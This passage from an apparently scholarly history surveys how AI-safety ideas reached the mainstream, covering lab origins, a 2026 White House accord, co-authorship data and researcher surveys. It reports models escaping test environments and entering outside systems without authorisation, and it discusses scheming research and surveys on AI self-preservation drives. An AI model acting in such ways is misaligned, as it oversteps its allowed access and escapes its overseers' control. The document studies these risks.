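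The first two examples have the same structure as Bostrom's argument. A designer writes down a reward *R* that leaves out something people value, and a capable system increases *R* at the expense of whatever is missing. One remedy in the paper is to subtract a penalty from *R* when the robot changes its surroundings. But the penalty is hard to define, because a robot that minimises all change might also try to stop people from moving things. A researcher could study this in a toy simulation and publish the result at an ordinary conference.

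"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) left superintelligence aside, arguing that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for discussing accidents and could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. The paper made it possible to work on AI safety without accepting any timeline for superintelligence. It was still directly linked to the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, because a grant from the programme that followed the conference supported the work of co-author Paul Christiano.

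### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's origins are easier to document than DeepMind's because some of the evidence predates the company. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended *Superintelligence*. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI.

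In May Altman told Musk in an email that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By December the two men and a group of researchers had announced OpenAI. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, was a former student of Geoffrey Hinton and came from the centre of mainstream neural network research.

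Altman's emails show that he raised concerns about AI before OpenAI had products to sell. They don't prove what he privately wanted, because he was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI, and the litigants chose which messages to put before the court. In a 2023 post, he credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. The post was partly a joke at Yudkowsky's expense, since it praised him for hastening AGI when he wanted to stop it, so the acknowledgements from 2015 are better evidence of the connection.

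Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Tallinn led the first investment round. The founders shared the fear that powerful AI might go badly, and several had worked on research that gave a technical reason to expect it soon.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's prediction error falls as its training grows. When they used computing power efficiently, the error was proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation therefore reduced the error by about 11%, and the trend held across many orders of magnitude. Four of the paper's ten authors later co-founded Anthropic. They could not use the curve to predict when a model would match people at most work, but it gave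 them a measured reason to expect that larger models would keep improving. Earlier advocates mostly had to extrapolate from the speed of computers.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2009 the AAAI panel had wanted to reassure the public about such outcomes.

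The statement included no date, mechanism or remedy. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Bengio and Russell signed that letter, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. In the terms sociologists use for movements, the laboratories' leaders accepted the diagnosis by signing the statement, without committing to a remedy.

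Critics suspected them of advertising their products' power or of inviting regulation that smaller competitors couldn't afford. Their signatures aren't enough to tell whether the critics were right. Altman had expressed the same fear in 2015, which counts against the simplest version of the charge, but signatories could sincerely believe the warning and still benefit from it commercially.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

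By 2026 people in the laboratories were saying that the feedback loop the AAAI panel had doubted was already under way. Google DeepMind had reported an early example in May 2025. Its coding agent AlphaEvolve, which ran on Gemini models, sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23% and cut the total training time by 1%. In October 2026 Jack Clark remarked that the singularity had begun. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could hardly keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

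On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including the danger that models will hack other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee should oversee all three layers.

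Much of this would have been familiar in Puerto Rico. MIRI and Russell had helped bring the word "alignment" into use around 2014 for the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. But none of the four layers depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The immediate stimulus was a set of recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and reached outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

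The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The same week, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned potential investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a claim that had once circulated on mailing lists.

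Trump also signed an executive order that day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As recently as June, he had signed an order that used the older term, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes an instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

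The order renamed AI without changing what the law covers. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A spam filter meets that definition. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to send the president proposed legislation defining the term.

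Bostrom used "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability, and a forecast of its arrival could turn out false, but under the federal definition it arrived decades ago. Some politicians have not accepted the change. Giella quotes Representative Ted Lieu, who expects Congress to reserve the term for models close to the older standard, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The use of "Super Intelligence" in official documents after September 2026 is therefore evidence that officials followed an order, and it reveals very little about what they expect from AI.

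### The researchers who objected

Many AI researchers never joined singularity advocates in this work. Their most common objection was that the danger was too far away. Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years. In 2015, Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

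These turned out to be poor estimates of how far AI had to go. One open problem in Selman's slides was interpreting a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam. People know at once that "it" means the table, and Selman doubted that machines could soon acquire the common sense to work this out. By the early 2020s, language models could handle most sentences of this kind. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems, and the models of 2026 have gone well past that level.

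The second argument in Ng's comparison, that nobody can usefully solve a problem before knowing what it will look like, has held up better. Yudkowsky's institute spent years on the mathematics of idealised reasoners, and laboratories now use little of that work to train language models. *Concrete Problems* drew its problems from existing machine learning systems, and those problems remained recognisable in later systems.

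Other critics attacked the idea of an intelligence explosion itself. In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that each step towards understanding intelligence exposes more complexity, which slows further progress. François Chollet, then at Google, argued in 2017 that science already improves its own tools but advances at a fairly steady pace because bottlenecks absorb the extra effort. AI systems that contribute to AI research weaken any claim that a self-improvement loop cannot start, but Chollet could still be right about bottlenecks, which could keep Yudkowsky's *k* below 1. The dispute has moved from whether machines can do AI research to how far their gains compound.

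A third group thought observers were mistaking performance for understanding. Brooks pointed out in 2017 that a person who can label a photograph of people playing frisbee can also answer questions about frisbees, whereas an image-labelling program could not. Mitchell argued in 2021 that success on narrow tasks is not a first step towards general intelligence, just as climbing a tree is not a first step to the moon. The warning against inferring general ability from a single test is still sound. Its proponents often inferred that language models would reach a limit, but systems that answer questions, write programs and prove theorems are poor examples of narrow ability.

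LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which evolved in social animals for other reasons. Bostrom's argument doesn't require such a desire, only a goal that is easier to reach by harmful means. In the incidents of 2026, models entered systems they had no permission to enter, which can be explained without assuming a desire for power. *Concrete Problems* had described accidents of roughly this type.

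Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their allies made a different argument in their 2023 reply to the pause letter. They said that talk of imaginary digital minds distracted from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, reproducing prejudice and concentrating power. Better AI does not refute this argument, which is about attention and who benefits from it. The critics can find some support in the White House accord, because the risks Mascellino lists from it concern hacking, biology and chemistry, not discrimination or working conditions. But a model that breaks into a stranger's computer is also a present harm, and most of the people who had prepared for it were people accused of looking too far ahead.

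### Persuasion or progress?

There are two simple explanations for the change between 2009 and 2023. Either singularity advocates persuaded the mainstream, or technical progress did.

Persuasion alone seems not to have been enough, since the AAAI panel's members had read the arguments and their views shifted less than one would then expect. Researchers also tend to credit technical results for changing their minds. Selman cited results in machine perception. Hinton told The New York Times in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that recent systems had changed his mind. Bengio has said that he knew the arguments for years but began to take them seriously after ChatGPT appeared. The most important advances also owed little to singularity circles. Hinton's group at the University of Toronto produced the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012,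 and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017.

Progress in AI only partly explains what researchers came to worry about. Someone who saw machines begin to recognise faces in 2014 could reasonably have worried about surveillance or unemployment, and many did. Those who worried about losing control of AI already had a vocabulary, a book, a conference and a source of grants to draw on. These were created largely by people who had taken the idea seriously when the AAAI panel had not.

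The two explanations also overlap, because singularity advocates helped to pay for some of the progress. Thiel provided most of the first funding for DeepMind, whose AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT alarmed Bengio, began because Altman and Musk feared what Google might build. This looks like performativity, in which a forecast of powerful AI helped to bring it about, but nobody can know what would have happened without Thiel. Hassabis might have found another investor, or Google might have built a similar laboratory with its own staff.

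The relative influence of singularity advocates' ideas and technical progress differs from case to case. Letters and acknowledgements from the time show that the advocates' ideas mattered before OpenAI had any product. DeepMind's founders already held such ideas and used the community to raise money. The case for technical progress is strongest for Hinton and Bengio, but it rests largely on their later accounts. Scientists may be more comfortable crediting an experiment than an argument they once dismissed.

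## Publication and co-authorship data: how separate the research communities are

Publication records cover thousands of researchers, while letters and recollections mostly concern a few dozen prominent people. The records show who works with whom and which topics reach the main conferences. They provide little evidence of what researchers believe, since a paper on making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests may read the same whether its authors expect superintelligence in five years or never.

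### Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers

The most detailed study of collaboration compares AI safety with AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. For their 2025 preprint, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a test, the safety list let through 41% of the papers it should have rejected, and the ethics list let through 56%. They therefore used a language model to check what each paper was mainly about, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

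Each paper's label came from its keywords. Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety (2,874), those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics (2,959), and the other 609 as mixed. Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers combined.

The main result concerns homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with one another. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. The rate was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the camps lowers each camp's rate but counts only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations within safety, these percentages imply about 77 within ethics and 36 between the two, so 177 of every 213 collaborations (83%) are within a camp.

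Some of this could happen by chance, so Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with null models, which are scrambled versions of it. One kept every collaboration but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The other kept each author's number of collaborators but changed who they were. Homophily was far higher in the real network than in either model. Given the proportions above, only about 51% of collaborations would have stayed within a camp if authors had ignored the divide when choosing partners.

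The 83.1% figure still probably overstates the separation. Co-authors share the papers that determine their labels, so two people who wrote all their papers together always end up in the same camp. Neither null model corrects for this. In addition, 51% of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record, but the three percentages fit together only if there are exactly two groups. The calculation must therefore either leave out the mixed authors, who are the most likely to connect the two fields, or assign each of them to a camp.

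Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile. They write in the abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics, but in their detailed results the 5% refers to authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and counted how many ran through the authors with the most collaborators.

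| Chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Collaborations scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the top 5% of authors appear in almost as many of the co-authorship chains between the two groups as with the real labels. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with safety and ethics, since a few prolific researchers would connect almost any two groups in this network.

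The distances between researchers suggest a modest gap. In the data, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The preprint also reports rates of 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of a random ethics researcher. Safety researchers are unusually close to one another, which accounts for part of the apparent divide.

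### Safety within machine learning

Roytburg and Miller measured the gap between two fields concerned about AI. They did not compare safety researchers with machine learning researchers in general. Their study covered only mainstream conferences, so it left out journals, company reports, preprints and forum posts, where much of the singularity-focused community publishes.

Their definition of safety was broad, too, with keywords such as "explainability" and "validation". Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reclassified 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers under a narrower definition centred on misuse, misalignment and loss of control of highly capable systems, and only 27.3% qualified. Most of the others were about the reliability of ordinary systems or about machine learning in general. The 83.1% figure therefore covers many people who have no obvious connection with the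 communities that grew out of the singularity idea.

Silva and Oduro's own study comes closer to measuring the wider gap. It used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics papers, and 97.1% of them appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences. The share depends heavily on how safety is defined. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a wider definition and puts safety at about 12% of papers at a similar set of conferences in 2025. The growth is not in doubt, and it began before 2020. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in research since 2015, the year of the Puerto Rico conference.

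Much less of the communities' distinctive work has reached these conferences. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted dealt with interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or the control of untrustworthy models. Just six were about strategy and forecasting. So AI timelines have had very little peer review at the field's main conferences, though forecasters also publish in workshops, journals and reports, which Silva and Oduro did not count.

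"Agent foundations", the mathematics of idealised reasoners that Yudkowsky's institute pursued, accounted for six conference papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282.

### Where safety ends and ethics begins

Silva and Oduro's main concern is racial harm. Only 11.3% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, and none names Black communities, while 77.8% of the ethics papers mention such harm. The gap is partly due to the definitions, which assign most research on social bias to ethics. Silva and Oduro coded the wording of abstracts separately, which gave a stronger result. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Even papers showing that toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English presented this as a matter of ethics.

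In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the boundary between the two groups is a mistake. They would count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. Their reason is that a field's boundaries influence who collaborates, what researchers read and which experts politicians consult. Redefining safety would make it harder to leave either group out of the discussion, though it would not by itself make them work together.

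The AI ethics and AI safety literatures may already be converging. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints and work from companies and non-profits, but not blog posts. It converted each title and abstract into numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar they were. The two fields grew more alike over time, mostly because safety papers moved towards ethics. Both now study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Some topics remain largely confined to one field, such as self-improving AI in safety and people's ability to challenge automated decisions in ethics.

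Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. Their result is also compatible with Roytburg and Miller's, because researchers can study the same problems without collaborating.

### From safety technique to standard practice

A genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 covers 129 organisations and people and 323 documented events, including foundings, publications and grants, between 2005 and June 2026. Strategy and theoretical foundations made up 67% of events up to 2013 but 6% from 2024 onwards, while technical safety work rose to about 60%.

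The compiler warns that event counts partly reflect how much effort went into collecting them, and that far more effort went into recent years. The early figure is also unreliable because it rests on only nine events up to 2013, six of them about strategy or foundations. From 2024 onwards the dataset has 82 events, not counting funding, and about five of them (6%) are about strategy or foundations. As with agent foundations, the share fell mainly because other topics grew.

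The clearest case of absorption is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version in 2017, partly as safety research. It later became a standard way to turn a language model into a usable assistant. In the genealogy's searches, preprints on RLHF and related methods grew about seventyfold, from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, while safety preprints as a whole grew about elevenfold, from 351 to 3,813.

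These counts exaggerate the technique's growth, because the search terms include names that researchers adopted only during the period. But RLHF's use in commercial products leaves little doubt that the mainstream absorbed it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) goes further and presents AI safety as a natural extension of how engineers make any technology reliable. However, its evidence is a map of terms from peer-reviewed papers, and many members of these communities avoid peer review.

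A technique's success is also weak evidence about the people who developed it. An engineer who uses RLHF to make a chatbot more polite may not know where the method came from or have any opinion about superintelligence. To find out whether the communities themselves have merged with the mainstream, a researcher would have to start with a list of members, perhaps forum users or graduates of AI safety training programmes, and track where they publish and with whom, which none of these studies does.

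### Two communities studying the same models

The history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, offers some evidence of how separate the researchers are. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 to distinguish his work on image-recognition models from methods that highlight important pixels. In 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language models. By then, language researchers had been studying the insides of such models for years and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018.

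The newcomers often came from outside the field, and many feared that AI could cause human extinction. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing it more widely because it might help companies build more dangerous systems. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed, and a conference database would have missed most of its work.

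When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, language researchers complained that they were reinventing old methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also reports the newcomers' reply that their detailed explanations gave a deeper understanding of how models behave. The groups then partly merged. Established researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" because students and funders were enthusiastic about it, and began to speak at the newcomers' meetings. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe titled a section "We are all mechanistic now", though the two groups still tended to prefer different conferences.

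This history supports both readings of the publication data. Insularity lasted for years, even though both groups were studying the same models with similar methods, and weakened once each group had something the other wanted. Work on forecasting and strategy has much less to offer a machine learning conference, so there is less reason to expect insularity to weaken in those areas.

### The case for and against insularity

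Defenders of the separate system mostly cite speed. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it much easier to hire people he already knows than to vet strangers. Peer review in computer science also has serious problems, including overworked reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviews. Many mainstream researchers now also rely on preprints and social media, so avoiding journals is no longer unique to AI safety.

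Short timelines provide another argument for speed. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects AGI within two years might see writing papers as standing around. A forecast can therefore help keep a community separate by making outside review seem like a waste of time. Researchers also have reasons for not publishing that don't depend on short timelines. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to.

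The main drawback is weaker scrutiny. Transformer, whose primary funder also supports much of the AI safety field, describes researchers who work, live and socialise with one another in a few cities, where groupthink can be mistaken for truth. It quotes critics of research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. They observe that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors who expect AGI soon, and they compare the danger of wishful interpretation to that in 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want stricter experiments. Because the researchers share these expectations, replication by people who don't is more valuable, though the findings may still be right.

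Insularity can also damage a community's credibility. Saphra compares academics' earlier suspicion of AI safety to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Interest has since grown quickly, and applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Most of this evidence is anecdotal, so it can't show whether avoiding outside review has saved enough time to justify the errors that reviewers might have caught.

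## Surveys: what AI researchers believe and who belongs to the communities

Surveys can reveal what researchers expect from AI, which co-authorship records don't show. But most AI researchers don't answer them, and nobody has a full list of the people in singularity-focused communities, so surveys of both groups describe only the people who chose to respond.

### The AI Impacts series

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley that began at MIRI. Its leader, Katja Grace, lists four rounds in the project's *FAQ*, from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two went to authors at two leading machine learning conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They widened the sample to six conferences and journals, offered $50 for a completed questionnaire, and received 2,778 replies,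 from about 15% of the people they contacted.

The survey's main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team gives some participants probabilities and asks for the year by which they think such AI will be feasible with each probability. It gives others years and asks how likely such AI is to be feasible by each one, which tends to produce later dates. The team then fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, and it may not match anyone's opinion. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, although neither of them thinks the chance is 50%.

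The headline date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, when the forecast also gave a 10% chance by 2027. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the change, though the 2023 survey also used a wider sample and so questioned a slightly different population.

Respondents disagreed about whether AI would turn out well, and many were themselves uncertain. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median probability respondents gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

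1,580 researchers replied to the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Yet they expected some advances much too late. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

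### Tasks, occupations and extinction

Some participants in the AI Impacts surveys are asked when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, they gave this on average a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. When the question was about "all tasks" instead, the 50% date was 2047, 69 years earlier.

The two answers are logically inconsistent. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But the two groups were random samples of the same respondents, so the difference must come from the questions. People given the occupations version first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then whichever job would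 be the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a robot operating on a patient may be more cautious than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

Reviewers can also mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap but describes the earlier milestone as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much weaker definition that comes from Müller and Bostrom's survey. A reader would conclude that researchers expect a long delay between matching a typical worker and replacing everyone, but both questions behind the 69-year gap were about replacing everyone.

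There is no agreed way to combine the answers. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski pooled both versions of the 2023 question. The median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, while a quarter of the experts gave it a 1% chance or less by 2048. A newspaper could fairly use the same data to report either that researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s or that they think it unlikely by then.

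Answers to the extinction question also vary with its wording. AI Impacts has asked it in four ways, and three of them produced a median of 5% in 2023. The fourth asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have received the lower figure. Naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to imagine. Depending on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

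The public is no more consistent. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). Only 28.4% expected AI ever to do all types of jobs as well as people, but 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Some respondents may have imagined a superintelligent machine that still couldn't do some manual jobs.

These effects are large enough to hide many of the differences that people want surveys to measure. A 13-year difference between two surveys may mean nothing if they define AGI differently, though a change of that size between two rounds of a survey is informative when the wording stays the same.

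### The researchers who don't reply

When only 15% of the researchers invited to a survey reply, the results may differ widely from the views of the field. Suppose that 40% of those who reply put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. They make up 6% of everyone invited. The true figure for the field could be anywhere from 6%, if no nonrespondents share their view, to 91%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

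The direction of the bias is unclear. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results for a forum, suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the questionnaire. The 2026 review of AGI forecasting warns instead that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the dates too early. AI Impacts tried to limit both problems by paying participants $50 and giving few hints about the subject in its invitations, though the payment probably matters more to a doctoral student than to a senior researcher at a technology company.

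Critics also object to the questions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. For their own survey, in mid-2024, they emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 replies. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only 5.3% of those invited finished it.

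Researchers each named the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. About 5% of researchers were most worried about hype. Most researchers (87%) thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their question can't support so strong a conclusion, because a researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction 5% likely, which is the AI Impacts median, could sensibly name misinformation. They also counted worries about alignment and control separately, and these account for another 4%. Their result does show that researchers rarely think first of the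 fear at the centre of the AI safety movement.

### Scaling, slowing down and stopping

AAAI, whose 2009 panel had doubted the intelligence explosion, asked about AGI again for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who replied, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite the survey's finding that 77% would prioritize an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

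The 76% figure is about whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI, not when AGI will arrive, though people often quote it as evidence that the field expects AGI to be far off. Someone could doubt that larger versions of current systems will be enough and still expect a new idea within five years. What counts as a "current approach" also changes quickly. Companies had just begun to sell models trained to reason at length before answering, and respondents could reasonably have disagreed about whether these counted.

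In the AAAI survey, 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted after 18 months of rapid progress and several incidents in which models broke into outside systems. But both results could also have been true in 2025, since a person who opposes a halt can support slowing down.

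### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship he was attending. His survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

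The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. Those in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

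Field's survey is also one of the few in which safety researchers and other AI experts answered the same questions at the same time. The figures are average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
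| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups disagree most about how serious the danger is and how soon it could come. They disagree much less about whether an advanced system would try to protect itself, one of the main premises of the case for worrying. Many academics seem to accept this premise but don't expect anyone to build such a system soon. If so, better evidence about timelines could change more minds than better arguments about AI's goals.

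The averages in the first column are all exact multiples of one seventh, so apparently only seven safety researchers answered these questions. Differences of more than one and a half points are still unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller ones could be.

Field's explanation is that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. The experts who were least familiar with its concepts were also the least concerned. One of these concepts is "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's argument that most goals give a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and only 21% knew it fairly well or better.

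However, familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The questionnaire also tested the safety community's own vocabulary, and some respondents evidently knew the idea without the name, since about half agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, which is a large part of what instrumental convergence means.

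### Who the members are

Members of singularity-focused communities have surveyed themselves for years, usually by posting a questionnaire on a forum or blog. In an early example, the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007 and found a young, secular and overwhelmingly male group. More of them placed themselves on the political left than called themselves libertarians, despite the Extropians' reputation for favoring free markets.

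LessWrong's surveys showed a similar population. Of the 1,090 people who took part in 2011, about 89% were men, the median age was 25, and computing was the most common occupation. More than half lived in the United States. Most were atheists, and roughly a third called themselves libertarian, about as many as called themselves liberal. The annual survey of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that has many rationalist readers, received about 6,000 responses in 2024. Only a minority of those readers consider themselves effective altruists, so the whole audience can't be treated as members of a movement.

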